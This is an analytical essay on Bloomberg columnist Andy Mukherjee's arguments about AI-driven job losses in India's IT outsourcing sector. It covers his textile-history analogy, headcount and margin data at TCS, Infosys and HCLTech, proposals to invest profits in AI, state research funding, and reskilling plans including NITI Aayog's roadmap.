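# Andy Mukherjee on policy responses to AI-driven white-collar job loss in Asia

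## Why Mukherjee thinks India's office jobs need a policy response

Andy Mukherjee is a Bloomberg Opinion columnist who covers industrial companies and financial services in Asia, according to his author page at Singapore's Business Times, which reprints his work. Since 2024 he has written about what would happen to India's office workers if AI can do the work that foreign companies now pay them for. His main concern is IT outsourcing, in which companies write and maintain software or run office processes for clients, often in another country.

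### How outsourcing makes money

Indian outsourcing grew on labour arbitrage, which means profiting from the gap between wages in the client's country and those in the country where the staff work. For example, a bank in New York might outsource its software work to a firm in Bengaluru. The firm posts a few engineers to the bank's offices to coordinate with large teams of coders in India. The bank pays less than it would pay its own programmers, the coders earn a good salary by local standards, and the firm keeps the difference.

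Firms in this business have grown by hiring. Singh (2026), in *How India's IT sector is facing up to the AI threat*, described the formula as winning a deal abroad, adding people and billing more hours. Huxiu's *AI做多印度，做空印度软件外包* (2026), an analysis on a Chinese business site, describes the workforce as a pyramid, with a few architects and project managers at the top and many young programmers at the bottom. The firms chiefly sell the time of those junior programmers, so a tool that saves programmers' time shrinks the bill unless the client orders more work or agrees to pay in some other way.

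Policy Circle's *India's outsourcing industry threatened by AI boom* cites a forecast by Nasscom, the industry's trade association, that the technology sector would pass $315 billion in revenue in the fiscal year to March 2026, with about six million direct employees. That is only around 1% of the Indian workforce, but the jobs are formal and salaried. The Star's *Code red for India's coders* (2026) described the people who hold them as a politically vocal middle class, concentrated in fast-growing cities such as Bengaluru, Hyderabad and Pune. If the coding jobs disappear, there is no obvious alternative employer. Mukherjee adds that software services have made up for the jobs that India's stunted industrial sector never created, which is why politicians still offer these employers free land to attract them.

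### The argument from cotton

Mukherjee (2024) made his case in *For an AI Lesson, India Must Look Back*, which Bloomberg published on 9 June 2024 and Business Standard reprinted the next day as *Here's why India should look back 300 years*. He starts with cotton spinning in the early 1700s, when Indian spinners were the best in the world. Turning 100 pounds of cotton into yarn then took 50,000 hours of work, but by 1795 machines had cut that to 300 hours.

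Mukherjee thinks that what happened in spinning may also happen in coding. He put the industry at $250 billion and 5 million workers, and cited a 2023 estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that generative AI (AI that produces text, code, images or other content on request) could cut the time needed to write code by 35% to 45% and the time needed to document it by nearly half. Those savings are modest compared with the ones in spinning, but Mukherjee expected them to be only the start. He expected that even complex programming would no longer need experts once machines rival human cognitive abilities.

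Mukherjee does not assume that faster work will make workers poorer. He asks whether the gains will go to customers or outsourcing firms, and within the firms, to shareholders or staff. He looks for an answer in the history of textiles. Spinning machines made yarn cheaper and increased demand for weavers, so the first wave of automation created well-paid work at the handloom. Then power looms mechanised weaving too, and the displaced workers had no other trade to go to. Handloom wages collapsed between 1800 and the early 1820s, with few gains elsewhere to make up for the loss. He fears that India will repeat the whole sequence, with everyone expecting the second phase to be as pleasant as the first.

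Mukherjee's AI equivalent of the power loom is a device with AI built in, which is an odd choice. He expected technology companies to recover their investment by selling such computers, phones and tablets, and the makers of the winning devices to control access to the best digital tutors and office assistants. But the power loom did the weaver's job, whereas a device that controls access to AI takes a share of the profit, which threatens outsourcing firms' revenue more than it directly threatens a coder's work.

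### Checking the history

Mukherjee took the story from *Learning From Ricardo and Thompson*, by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology economists Acemoglu and Johnson (2024). He reports their main facts accurately. Their spinning figures match his and include intermediate steps of 2,000 hours after 1780, 1,000 around 1790 and 300 around 1795. Their wage figures are starker than any in the column. A handloom weaver earned about 240 pence a week in 1806 and 99 in 1820, and real earnings fell to roughly a quarter of their level in the good years before 1800.

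Mukherjee misdates David Ricardo's change of mind about machinery. Ricardo, the classical economist and member of Parliament, first held that machinery did not reduce the demand for labour and later reversed his view. As a sign of the change, Mukherjee quotes an 1819 speech in which Ricardo called inadequate wages one of "two great evils". Acemoglu and Johnson identify this as his maiden speech, of 25 March 1819. But the quoted words concern low pay and do not mention machinery, and in the same year Ricardo told the Commons that machinery "did not lessen the demand for labor", the line Mukherjee presents as the old view. Ricardo reversed his position in 1821, when he added a chapter called "On Machinery" to the third edition of his *Principles*. Some historians read even that chapter as allowing for a recovery in the long run. The error does not affect the column's economic argument.

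Other details in the paper matter more for India, including the order of events. The number of handloom weavers grew from 184,000 in 1806 to 240,000 in 1820 while their pay was collapsing, and it was still about 240,000 in 1831. Most weavers left the trade after that, and by 1850 only 40,000 remained. The headcount in 1820 was therefore a misleading measure of the trade's health.

The power loom also doesn't explain all of the fall in weavers' pay. Piece rates for muslin at Bolton were dropping soon after 1800, when almost all cotton weaving was still done by hand, and Britain had only about 2,400 power looms in 1813. Weaving was easy to learn and cheap to enter, so an excess of weavers probably caused part of the fall before power looms caused the rest. An industry that recruits tens of thousands of graduates for junior coding jobs could be exposed in the same way.

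Acemoglu and Johnson also give politics more weight than Mukherjee's column does. They argue that automation raises wages when it comes with new tasks for people or enough hiring in related trades, and that even then workers need the power to claim a share. British weavers had no legal right to bargain collectively, and fewer than one in ten adult men could vote before 1832. India's coders can vote, which is a reason to doubt that they must repeat the weavers' experience and the paper's best support for treating the outcome as a matter of policy.

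The wage evidence comes from Britain, where weavers lost out to factories in their own country, whereas the Indian spinners in Mukherjee's opening lost out to factories abroad. Outsourcing looks more like the spinners' case, since clients can buy AI tools directly from American companies and need not pass any of the saving to India. On that reading, his analogy is if anything too optimistic, because the mill owners' profits at least stayed in Britain, where people could argue over how to share them.

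### "Ricardo 1.0"

Mukherjee says Indian technology companies are "stuck on Ricardo 1.0", meaning that they hold Ricardo's first opinion and have not reached his second. They expect AI to create related work, as the spinning jenny did. The optimists say that people will have to write the prompts and that India's many languages will require local applications. Mukherjee quotes Nandan Nilekani, co-founder and chairman of Infosys, India's second-largest outsourcing firm. Nilekani said that foundation models (large, costly models trained on broad data, on which many applications are built) were for people with capital, and that India's advantage was its population and their aspirations.

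Mukherjee sees this as a bet that the handloom years will last. In 2024 he argued that the firms should invest their own money in AI. The industry was shrinking for the first time in more than a quarter of a century, though he acknowledged that some of the downturn might be cyclical rather than caused by AI.

### A harder line in 2026

By January 2026 Mukherjee was less cautious. After Infosys raised its sales forecast and its shares jumped more than 10%, he asked in a column reprinted by Deccan Herald whether the celebrations were premature. He wrote that some talented engineers were becoming many times more productive with tools such as Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, and that as this continued, "most other programmers will become obsolete". He wondered whether Tata Consultancy Services (TCS), the largest of the firms, needed its 582,000 employees. When ChatGPT appeared in late 2022,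 analysts had expected TCS to earn about $37 billion in the year to March 2026, but their estimate had since fallen to $29 billion.

Besides AI, Mukherjee pointed to trade tensions that had made clients reluctant to spend, a new $100,000 fee on American H-1B work visas that would raise costs, and new Indian labour codes that had increased what employers owe their staff. He also identified an older problem, slow productivity growth. Value added per employee at the five largest firms had risen from $34,000 in 2015 to only about $40,000, less than 2% a year, which he blamed on their reluctance to invest in fixed capital for their workers. The firms could now invest more aggressively or make deeper cuts, but cuts would be politically awkward.

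Mukherjee blames underinvestment in both columns, though more forcefully in the second. The second column also drops the loom comparison and the idea that AI's threat would arrive through devices, although a coding agent that does a programmer's job resembles the power loom much more closely than a device does. He doesn't ask the government for a specific programme to protect coders in either column. The case for one has to be inferred from his premises that AI removes the work, firms do not prepare, and the rest of the economy has too few comparable jobs.

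### What has happened to the jobs

Press counts show outsourcing jobs both falling and rising. NDTV's *Age Of The Pink Slip*, an opinion piece, reported that the four biggest firms lost a net 9,100 people in April to June 2026. Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026) reported that the top five grew their workforces between April and September. The two counts cover different firms and months. Comparing closing headcounts a year apart, using the companies' own results, is more reliable.

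| Company | End of September 2025 | End of September 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCS | 593,314 | 598,056 | +4,742 |
| Infosys | 331,991 | 332,542 | +551 |
| HCLTech | 226,640 | 230,339 | +3,699 |

The TCS figures come from The Quint (2025) and Dhruvaraj's *TCS adds 4,458 employees in Q2, on boards 10,000 freshers* (2026). The headline and text of Dhruvaraj's article give different figures for the quarter's hiring, but the closing total is clear. The Infosys figures follow from EconoTimes' *Infosys Adds 4,480 Employees as IT Services Attrition Falls to 12.7%* (2026), and the HCLTech figures from IANS's *HCLTech adds 6,450 employees in Q2, highest quarterly hiring in 16 quarters* (2026).

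Together the three firms employed about 1.16 million people in September 2026, 0.8% more than a year before. The comparison makes TCS's growth look stronger because the year began just after it had lost 19,755 people in a single quarter. That was its steepest fall ever, according to Bloomberg's *AI Push Drives Record Job Cuts at Top India Private Employer TCS* (2025), and it included people who left by choice. In September 2026 TCS still had about 15,000 fewer employees than in June 2025, but about 16,000 more than when Mukherjee asked whether it needed 582,000 people. The totals did not show mass obsolescence by the autumn of 2026.

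The Economist had similarly concluded in August that AI had not yet destroyed India's IT industry. The article, which The Straits Times reprinted as *India's IT sector is surviving artificial intelligence* (2026), acknowledged that the tasks outsourced to India are among those AI is best suited to take over, and that AI was making life harder for many graduates.

Export figures support that view. India's software services exports rose 8.2% to $221.4 billion in the year to March 2026, according to central bank data that Huxiu reported. IT services grew 12%, while the outsourcing of routine business processes barely grew. The equivalent of the new weaving jobs may be at multinationals' own centres in India, which take on engineering and AI work directly and employ 2.36 million people. It is uncertain how many more workers they can absorb. The World Bank found in April 2026 that hiring had slowed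 at multinational affiliates, as Policy Circle noted. An earlier World Bank report had found that job listings fell by about 20% after ChatGPT's release in the occupations most exposed to AI and least dependent on human judgement.

IT firms are also still hiring new recruits. HCLTech took on 6,136 in the September quarter of 2026, up from 1,056 in the previous quarter. One good quarter is weak evidence, though, and Das (2026), in *India's Top IT Firms Add 16,055 Employees*, reported that experts warned the hiring did not necessarily mean steady demand had returned. Revenue in the same quarter grew only 2.3% at HCLTech, 1.2% at Infosys and 0.5% at TCS, and did not grow at Wipro, according to EconoTimes' *HCLTech Leads Four Major Indian IT Firms in Q2 Revenue Growth* (2026).

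Clients are claiming some of the gain from AI by asking for more work at lower prices, as Tuoi Tre News reports in *AI reshapes India's IT services sector contracts as clients demand more* (2026). Shareholders have not lost out so far. TCS kept an operating margin of 24% and Infosys one of 21%, which Dhruvaraj (2026), in *India's IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures*, attributes partly to AI-led productivity. The weavers' history makes pay a better test than headcount of how staff are faring, but the evidence on pay is poor. Mukherjee says that entry-level salaries have been stagnant for a decade, but most of that decade had passed before ChatGPT existed.

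## Investing outsourcing profits in AI

Mukherjee's first remedy calls for more action by companies than by governments. In his June 2024 column, he proposed that India's outsourcing firms respond to AI by paying less of their cash to shareholders and investing more of it in AI instead. The firms pay shareholders through dividends and share buybacks, in which a company purchases its own shares.

### The case he made in 2024

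Mukherjee based his argument on the expectation that whoever owns the AI will keep most of the gains. He supported his prediction about AI devices by quoting Nilesh Jasani, founder of the Singapore investment fund GenInnov. A firm that only writes code for clients would then have little bargaining power. Mukherjee concluded that the outsourcers might have to copy Microsoft and Alphabet, Google's parent company.

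Ten years earlier, he wrote, neither company saw a need to invest all the money from advertising and subscriptions. By 2024 both were spending about a third of the cash from their operations on data centres, equipment and other long-lived assets. Infosys and TCS, he complained, "seem to have ignored the memo". He put this down to incentives. The founders were already rich and publicly admired, so they had little reason to gamble on research, while young engineers would suffer if the firms fell behind.

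Mukherjee did not think money was the obstacle. Washington was giving grants and loans to the chipmakers Samsung and TSMC, and Elon Musk's company xAI had just raised $6 billion. Closer to India, the rulers of Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were competing for economic influence, and he called their rivalry a "wishing tree" for Indian entrepreneurs. Only the Gulf was a plausible source of funds for an Indian outsourcing firm, and investors there would have wanted part of the ownership that Mukherjee was urging the firms to acquire.

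Mukherjee did not say what the firms should buy. Models, data centres and devices are very different businesses, so the cost of his remedy is hard to estimate.

### What it would have meant at TCS

TCS publishes enough detail to try the comparison with Alphabet and Microsoft. These figures come from its accounts (TCS, 2026), with percentages of operating cash added.

| $ million | Year to March 2025 | Year to March 2026 |
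|---|---|---|
| Operating cash | 6,078 | 6,143 |
| Dividends to TCS shareholders | 5,249 (86%) | 4,408 (72%) |
| Property and equipment | 345 (6%) | 424 (7%) |
| Purchases of other companies | 0 | 748 (12%) |

To reach a third in the latest year, TCS would have had to spend about $2 billion on property and equipment, $1.6 billion more than it did. If the difference had come entirely out of dividends, shareholders would have received 37% less. TCS could also have drawn on the almost $4.9 billion it held in cash, bank deposits and short-term investments at the end of the year.

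Mukherjee's explanation about billionaire founders doesn't fit TCS very well, though. Its parent holding company, Tata Sons, owned 71.7% of the shares, so it received about $3.2 billion of that year's dividends and could have changed the dividend policy on its own.

Infosys paid out even more relative to its means. Infosys' *Financial Capital* (2026), part of its annual report, reports that the company returned over 37,500 crore rupees (a crore is 10 million), or about $4.2 billion, to shareholders for the year to March 2026. Its free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, was 33,097 crore. The payout included an 18,000 crore buyback, its largest ever, according to Infosys' *Strong Q3 Performance* (2026). That year was unusual. Over two years, Infosys returned 82% of its free cash flow, close to its five-year target of 85%.

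Like Mukherjee, Bardia and Sood (2025) questioned the buyback, asking in the Indian business daily Mint whether Infosys was putting shareholder returns ahead of investment in AI. Phil Fersht, who runs the outsourcing research firm HFS Research, told them that buybacks were the easiest way to prop up confidence while firms worked out how to operate in the AI era.

However, capital expenditure is a rough measure of investment in AI. It includes data centres, so a firm could reach Mukherjee's benchmark without owning an AI model. It also leaves out most researchers' pay, which companies usually count as a running cost. Alphabet and Microsoft had customers for their data centres because they also rent computing power to other businesses, whereas an outsourcing firm needs little besides offices and computers.

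NITI Aayog, the Indian government's policy think tank, made a more modest proposal, advising large service companies to raise research and development spending to 1–2% of revenue, Huxiu reports. At TCS that would be $300 million to $600 million a year. The think tank's concern, similar to Mukherjee's, was that India has about 20% of the world market for technology services but only 1–3% of the market for software that companies rent online.

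### Nilekani's case, and the reply

Nilekani, the Infosys chairman, rejected the premise, saying that foundation models should be left to those with capital. He said India's advantage lay "not in compute, cloud, or chips". If he is right, Indian firms lose little by renting models from abroad, because they can earn money by making those models work for clients.

Banks, retailers and telecoms companies run complicated systems, some of them decades old, and TCS's chief executive called it "far-fetched" that a language model would replace everyone who looks after them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *TCS Is In Advanced Talks for More AI Data Centres In India*. Investors were less sure, and in February 2026 new automation tools from the American companies Anthropic and Palantir helped give Indian software exporters' shares their worst day in nearly six years. Even then, the brokerage Motilal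 Oswal estimated that AI would eliminate 9% to 12% of industry revenue over four years, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s AI push raises analyst concerns over Indian IT services revenues*. That would hurt the industry but leave most of its business intact.

Mukherjee gave his fullest reply in February 2025, in a column reprinted by Advisor Perspectives (2025). The Chinese start-up DeepSeek had just released AI models built for a fraction of what its American rivals spent. Two years earlier, Sam Altman, a founder of OpenAI, had said it was "completely hopeless" for an Indian start-up to attempt a foundation model on $10 million. Mukherjee thought DeepSeek had shown that Silicon Valley exaggerated the costs, which removed Nilekani's main objection.

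He also argued that the firms' own plan would not last. They expected to profit by building customised digital assistants for global companies, but he expected AI to take over most programming anyway, which would make India a "permanent importer of AI tools". Adapting foreign models to Indian languages would not prevent this either, since Jasani expected foreign products to do the same job and much more.

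The columnist Dinesh Narayanan drew the opposite lesson from the same event, as the title of his piece, *DeepSeek Shows Why Nandan Nilekani Is Right* (2025), shows. He wrote it nine days before Mukherjee's column appeared on Advisor Perspectives. Cheap models make it easier for India to build its own, but India also loses less by not having one.

### Could the firms have competed?

The outsourcers could not have matched the leading AI companies with their own cash. xAI raised $6 billion in 2024, about as much cash as TCS's operations generate in a year. According to a Bloomberg estimate reported by People Matters, a one-gigawatt data centre could cost $35 billion to $50 billion, or six to eight years of TCS's operating cash.

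Talent was scarce too. Carnegie Endowment (2025) described capital, talent and advanced research as concentrating in a few firms and even fewer countries. By Mukherjee's figures, China had 47% of top-tier AI talent, the United States 18% and India 5%. India's share was low because most Indian researchers emigrate. In ThePrint's *To trade coders for Legos, India needs a better deal*, published in early 2026, he added that leading researchers expected stock options that were too risky for Indian tycoons to offer.

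In his 2025 column, however, Mukherjee expected breakthroughs to come from a cheaper approach, with hundreds of attempts to build models at a few million dollars each. Two hundred attempts at $5 million each would cost $1 billion, less than a quarter of what TCS paid in dividends in the year to March 2026. Together, the large firms could have afforded that without much strain.

Selling the results would have been harder. DeepSeek released its models under open-source licences, so an Indian model of similar quality would have competed with one that clients could download. The firms would have gained expertise and perhaps some independence from American suppliers, but probably not the profits Mukherjee had in mind when he pointed to Alphabet and Microsoft.

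### What they have bought since

TCS has started to spend, mainly on buildings and power. In October 2025 it announced a one-gigawatt data centre business. A Mint article carried by Magzter put the cost at $6.5 billion and noted that the other four large firms were instead adding AI to their existing services. TCS partnered with TPG, an American private equity firm, rather than with a Gulf investor. The two planned to put up to $2.1 billion of equity into the venture, called HyperVault, and EnterpriseAM reported that TPG could own up to 49%.

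TCS expected to contribute about $1 billion, with TPG and lenders supplying the rest. Spread over the project's planned five to seven years, that is at most $200 million a year, or about 3% of operating cash. Adding this to its existing spending on property and equipment would bring TCS's investment to only about a tenth of its operating cash, far short of a third.

HyperVault's customers are the companies that own the AI. TCS (2026) announced with its annual results that OpenAI had agreed to an initial 100 megawatts, with an option to expand to one gigawatt. In September 2026 TCS said that HyperVault had secured 264 acres in Hyderabad for a campus of up to one gigawatt. The campus would serve frontier AI companies and hyperscalers, which operate the largest cloud data centres. HyperVault and its partners expect to invest up to 70,000 crore rupees, or about $7.4 billion according to The Next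 Web's *TCS commits $7.4B to a one-gigawatt AI campus in Hyderabad* (2026). That is far below the Bloomberg estimate for a facility of this size, so the tenants will probably rent space from TCS and supply most of the chips themselves.

Infosys has stayed closer to Nilekani's position. Its *Revenue crosses $20 billion mark with resilient growth of 3.1%* (2026) lists collaborations with Anthropic, the chipmaker Intel, and the coding-tool makers Cursor and Cognition. Cursor's chief executive said that Infosys was giving coding agents to more than 100,000 of its engineers. So the company is adopting AI on a large scale using tools that other companies own.

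### Would owning AI keep coders employed?

Mukherjee warned in his 2024 column that high payouts could "jeopardize the future of young engineers", but he did not explain how investment would protect them. A firm that owned an excellent coding model would have a strong reason to use it in place of junior programmers. Owning a data centre does little for them either. TCS employs almost 600,000 people but expects the Hyderabad project to create several thousand direct and indirect jobs.

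It is clearer how shareholders could gain. Huxiu reports that AI has freed capacity equal to 20,000 employees at Wipro, another of the large firms, and that TCS has tied 80% of its business services contracts to results. When a client pays for a result, a supplier that needs fewer people can keep the saving. TCS's operating margin, excluding one-off costs, reached a four-year high of 25% in the year to March 2026, although revenue fell by 0.5%. It ended that year with 584,519 employees, about 28,500 fewer than in June 2025. AI may not explain all of this, and TCS has since hired again, but the figures show that profit margins can rise while jobs are cut.

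In the 2025 column, Mukherjee argued that homegrown models, if they cost less to license than foreign ones, would spread faster through Indian industry, and that the resulting "surge in efficiency" would absorb displaced coders. But cheap foreign models would have the same effect, and DeepSeek's were already available. His argument also depends on efficiency creating enough new work elsewhere, an assumption close to the optimism he had mocked a year earlier as "Ricardo 1.0".

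By early 2026, Mukherjee no longer expected the outsourcers to preserve these jobs. He wrote that TCS and Infosys might protect their margins by shrinking their workforces, and that they would eventually stop being large employers. "Let today's 6 million code-writing jobs shrink," he advised, as long as politicians opened other careers to students. The stronger case for Indian ownership is that it would keep more of the profits in India, where the government could tax them. Coders would benefit only if the government spent some of that revenue on them.

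### Turning to the state

Mukherjee had already lost patience with the firms by February 2025. Because the private sector was too risk-averse to fund uncertain research, he wrote, the state would have to step in with "massive government support for research universities and institutions". This too was his own proposal in answer to AI. He compared the $1.2 billion that the government had committed to its IndiaAI Mission in 2024 with a $24 billion subsidy programme for manufacturers. (The version in the Taipei Times (2025) reverses one of his criticisms: it has the private sector "not" short on intent, where the Advisor Perspectives text has it short.)

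Mukherjee accused India of watching from the sidelines, which was unfair to the government by then. His column left out the government's effort to develop foundation models. The Diplomat's *India's AI Awakening* (2025) recounts that the government invited Indian companies to propose such models on 30 January 2025. Narayanan reported that the finance minister had backed the effort with a funding increase of more than 1,000%, that India had procured about 18,600 high-end chips, and that the technology minister expected a model within eight to ten months.

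A year later the government had 38,000 graphics processing units, the chips that developers use to train AI, and had selected 12 start-ups for its foundation model programme, according to the Press Information Bureau's *AI@Work* (2026). It was also supporting 500 doctoral students. The start-ups' projects ranged from medical diagnosis to engineering simulation, but several concerned Indian languages and speech, where Jasani expected foreign products to win.

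Mukherjee still thought public universities were short of chips. In his early 2026 column, he proposed that for every 100 megawatts a hyperscaler uses in India, it should give 5% of its high-bandwidth memory chips to a national research cloud. Manufacturers package that memory with AI processors, so he presumably meant the processors as well. He did not make clear whether the percentage would rise with the size of the site. He hoped that university breakthroughs in fields such as chemistry and drug discovery would finally persuade Indian businesses to invest.

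India can bargain with the incentives it offers foreign companies. The central government has offered them a 20-year tax holiday for AI data centres, and Mukherjee cited media reports that the state of Andhra Pradesh had offered Google $2.4 billion in incentives for a $15 billion site. The central government would have had more bargaining power if it had asked for the chips before offering the tax holiday.

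## Education, reskilling and support for displaced workers

Mukherjee has described the troubles of India's young graduates in much more detail than ways to train or support them. His proposals for universities, such as research funding and access to AI chips, would mainly help scientists. His one hopeful idea for other students is that India could produce millions of people to supervise AI. None of his main columns on AI and Indian jobs calls for unemployment pay or cash transfers.

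### The "timepass" generation

In January 2025 Mukherjee wrote about idle young people in a column that The Star reprinted as *‘Timepass’ is India’s way of lying flat* (2025). "Timepass" is Indian English for an unimportant activity that fills the hours. He compares the habit with China's "lying flat" movement, whose followers stop competing for better careers. Craig Jeffrey, a geographer at the University of Melbourne, had used the word as the title of a 2010 book about unemployed youth in Meerut, a city near New Delhi. These young people had ambitions but no means of achieving them, so they made a show of hanging out.

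Mukherjee thinks the problem has got worse since then. The respectable careers that young people are waiting for have become hard to find, and he expects AI to "make them rarer still". He says nothing else about AI in the column. Most of it is about what people do while they wait, and largely they watch short videos on their phones and tip the performers a cent or two. The more desperate try to enter the United States illegally, and some have been duped into joining the Russian army.

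Mukherjee scorns politicians who treat any of this as success. Prime Minister Narendra Modi had presented India's first National Creator Awards, and the chief minister of Uttar Pradesh had boasted that 5,600 young people from his state had gone to work on building sites in Israel. Mukherjee proposes no remedy, and the only income support in his column comes from families. He predicts that in ten years the authorities may face nihilistic young people who want to retreat from society and whose parents are rich enough to let them.

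### How many graduates are out of work

Mukherjee's main statistic is a 29% unemployment rate among young graduates, from a 2024 report by the International Labour Organization, a United Nations agency. He does not give the age range or the survey year. The rate was about nine times that of people who cannot read or write, probably because poor people cannot afford to wait for a suitable job.

Newer estimates vary widely. Muralidharan's *India does not need more graduates; it needs better-prepared graduates* cites Azim Premji University's *State of Working India 2026*, while Pokharna's *AI and the vanishing first job* (2026) uses the government's Periodic Labour Force Survey.

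| Group | Unemployment rate | Age range | Origin of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young graduates | 29% (women 34%) | Not given | ILO report, 2024 |
| Young graduates | About 40% | 15 to 25 | Azim Premji University, 2026 |
| Graduates | 11.2% | Not given | Periodic Labour Force Survey, 2025 |
| Whole labour force | 3.1% | Not given | Periodic Labour Force Survey, 2025 |

The 40% figure covers people who have just left college, many of them still looking for a first job. The 11.2% figure presumably includes older graduates who found work long ago. Both figures are consistent with a slow and difficult start to working life. According to the Azim Premji report, only 7% of young graduates get a permanent salaried job within a year.

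Much of this has little to do with AI. Jeffrey described the same waiting more than a decade before ChatGPT, and the ILO figures cover the economy just after the pandemic. Vaishnav and Abraham (2026), in *India’s Youth Boom Meets a Jobs Bust*, discuss graduate unemployment alongside India's stalled structural transformation, the slow movement of workers from farming into more productive industries. If that is the main cause, teaching graduates to use AI will not help most of them much.

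### Who will train beginners?

Mukherjee began to focus his argument on AI in November 2025, after Amazon cut 14,000 corporate jobs worldwide. In *Amazon’s Layoffs Show How AI Is Coming for India*, Mukherjee (2025) warned that the threat had spread from junior programmers to other office staff, including those in finance and marketing. He cited a study of nearly 200 years of labour markets by Huben Liu and co-authors, who expect AI to threaten mental work that requires less than five years of specific vocational preparation, which includes many entry-level jobs.

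In the full text, reprinted by Advisor Perspectives (2025), Mukherjee raises a problem that Luis Garicano of the London School of Economics and a co-author had identified. If AI does the routine work, employers may have little reason to train fresh graduates, who may then struggle to reach better-paid jobs. A beginner's simple work helps pay for the training. Once AI can do that work more cheaply, training becomes purely a cost to the employer, and the employee may leave as soon as it is finished.

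Pokharna sees this happening in India. Outsourcing firms used to hire graduates who were not very productive, train them and move them up to more valuable work. AI lets the firms produce as much with fewer recruits, so Pokharna expects the damage to come mostly through slower hiring. Even a modest slowdown matters because 8 to 10 million people enter the workforce each year.

In the Amazon column, Mukherjee proposes his own responses to AI, but they do not address the training problem. He wants more fundamental research, an end to share buybacks at outsourcing firms, and generous tax breaks for research and development at other companies. His example is a drugmaker that uses AI to discover new molecules instead of copying Western medicines. These measures might create jobs for scientists and, eventually, for others, but none gives employers a reason to hire beginners, as a subsidy for trainees'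 wages would. He says only that young people may invest in their own training.

### From writing code to supervising AI

Mukherjee's clearest statement on reskilling is in his early 2026 column in ThePrint. He expects AI to create a lot of new work but doubts that today's coders can easily learn to do it. A coder may be able to write a short program that processes a refund for a retailer, but it is much harder to design rules for when an AI agent may give an angry customer a $50 voucher without asking anyone. He predicts that clients will pay only for people who can "audit intelligence".

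Mukherjee wants India to prepare students for work other than coding. He writes that politicians "must open other pathways for students" because they are promoting AI over human labour. He thinks that, with some imagination, the government could create several times as many AI supervisors and managers as India now has coders. They would oversee AI agents and robots for companies around the world. He presents these jobs as a fair return for the land and power that India gives to foreign data centres.

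This too is his own proposal, and in principle it would reach far more people than the 6 million coders. But he does not say what the students would study or how a government would create the jobs. Another weakness is that one supervisor can oversee many agents, and each agent needs less supervision as it improves. Employment would grow only if the amount of work done by AI grew faster than the number of agents each person could manage.

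It is also unclear how good these jobs would be. A white paper from the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, described in IANS's *IIT Madras White Paper on AI and jobs calls for India-specific* (2026), distinguishes jobs in which people still do the main work, with AI as a tool, from jobs in which AI has taken over most of the skills and people mainly check the results. An AI supervisor could easily end up in the second kind of job. The paper is more encouraging about existing staff, because it found that every job in its sample had changed rather than simply disappeared. This suggests that employers should retrain people before they lose their jobs.

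### The government's roadmap

NITI Aayog, the Indian government's think tank, published a much more detailed plan in October 2025. Its *Roadmap for Job Creation in the AI Economy* proposes reskilling and education on a national scale. Nasscom and the consultancy BCG helped produce it, and its expert council included executives from Infosys and three other outsourcing firms, so it partly reflects what the industry wants from the state.

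India had 7.5 to 8 million technology workers in 2023, including those employed in other industries. The roadmap projects that the number could fall to 6 million by 2031 if the country carries on as usual, or rise to 10 million with the right action. The customer service workforce, which started at 2 to 2.5 million, could fall to 1.8 million or rise to 3.1 million. The foreword's figure of "up to 4 million new opportunities" in technology is misleading because it is the difference between the two projections for 2031. Growth from the 2023 level would be at most 2.5 million.

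Mukherjee hopes for three times as many supervisors as there are coders today, which would be 18 million people. That is almost twice the entire technology workforce projected in the roadmap's best case.

To reach that best case, NITI Aayog recommends an India AI Talent Mission, a single body to coordinate programmes that various ministries now run separately. The Mission would:

- teach AI at every level from school to university;
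- attract researchers from abroad with grants, good salaries and a special visa;
- reskill the current workforce.

The reskilling plan is the least substantial of the three. It consists mainly of flexible master's and doctoral courses for people already in the industry, plus AI literacy classes through existing national apprenticeship and skills schemes. An advanced degree might suit an experienced engineer, but it is less obviously useful to a first-line support agent, whom the roadmap describes as replaceable by today's AI.

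The roadmap gives no budget for the Mission. It reviews programmes India had already started, often critically. AI lessons had reached schools unevenly, and there were too few trained teachers. An industry programme run with Microsoft had enrolled 1.86 million undergraduates in virtual internships, but few completed them. The IndiaAI Mission was funding 100 doctoral fellowships a year, which NITI Aayog considered too few.

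Mukherjee doesn't mention the roadmap in the Amazon column, which came out within weeks of it, or in the early 2026 column. The later column mentions a plan to make 500 universities "AI-ready", but only to argue for giving researchers more chips, so it is unclear what he thinks of the reskilling plan.

### Training without jobs

The most serious objection to reskilling is that it fails if there are no jobs for retrained workers. Catherine Thorbecke, another Bloomberg Opinion columnist, argued this in June 2026 in a column reprinted by the Taipei Times. She fears that retraining will become a "comforting lie" that lets politicians and companies accept mass unemployment and then blame the people who lose their jobs.

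Thorbecke's main evidence comes from the United States, which offered retraining to workers who lost factory jobs. She calls the results weak at best, and quotes Molly Kinder of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, who ranks retraining among the worst-performing labour market policies. Thorbecke also notes that the earlier advice to "learn to code" has aged badly, because software engineering is now one of the occupations most exposed to AI.

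Evidence from American factory workers is an imperfect guide to how Indian programmers will fare, because the programmers are better educated and may find it easier to change occupation. But education does not create vacancies, a point that OrissaPost's *India’s Jobs Crisis* makes with Indian examples. Colleges can teach climate-resilient construction, but the skill is wasted if public works departments keep recruiting by the old criteria. The article concludes that education reform without job reform produces "another certificate factory". Muralidharan, by contrast, puts more of the blame on how colleges prepare their graduates, and criticises the government for pushing up enrolment while graduate unemployment rises.

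NITI Aayog's roadmap expects the outsourcing industry's revenue to grow by 3% to 9% a year and the price of each employee's work to rise by 5% to 8%, partly because the average employee will be more skilled. The number of jobs grows only if revenue grows faster than price. It would grow by almost 4% a year under the most favourable combination of these figures and fall by nearly 5% under the least favourable. Reskilling can help firms to win new business, but if it does not, they will need fewer of these more skilled and more expensive employees to earn the same revenue.

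Training could fill one shortage, that of AI specialists. The roadmap cites a Nasscom report that India had only half the AI specialists it needed, and that demand would grow from at most 850,000 in 2024 to more than 1.25 million in 2026. Courses for specialists can therefore lead to jobs, but 400,000 extra positions over two years are few compared with the millions of people who enter the workforce each year.

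Thorbecke still sees a role for training, but she wants it to lead to actual jobs. She recommends public investment in care and education work, with more apprenticeships and better pay, and she wants workers to have a say in how employers use AI. Mukherjee worries that coders will struggle to learn the new work, while Thorbecke worries that the new work won't exist or will be badly paid.

### Income between jobs

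Because training does not replace lost wages, Thorbecke also suggests "transition insurance" for people who lose their jobs, though she does not explain how it would work. Neither the NITI Aayog roadmap nor Mukherjee's columns on coders and graduates propose income support.

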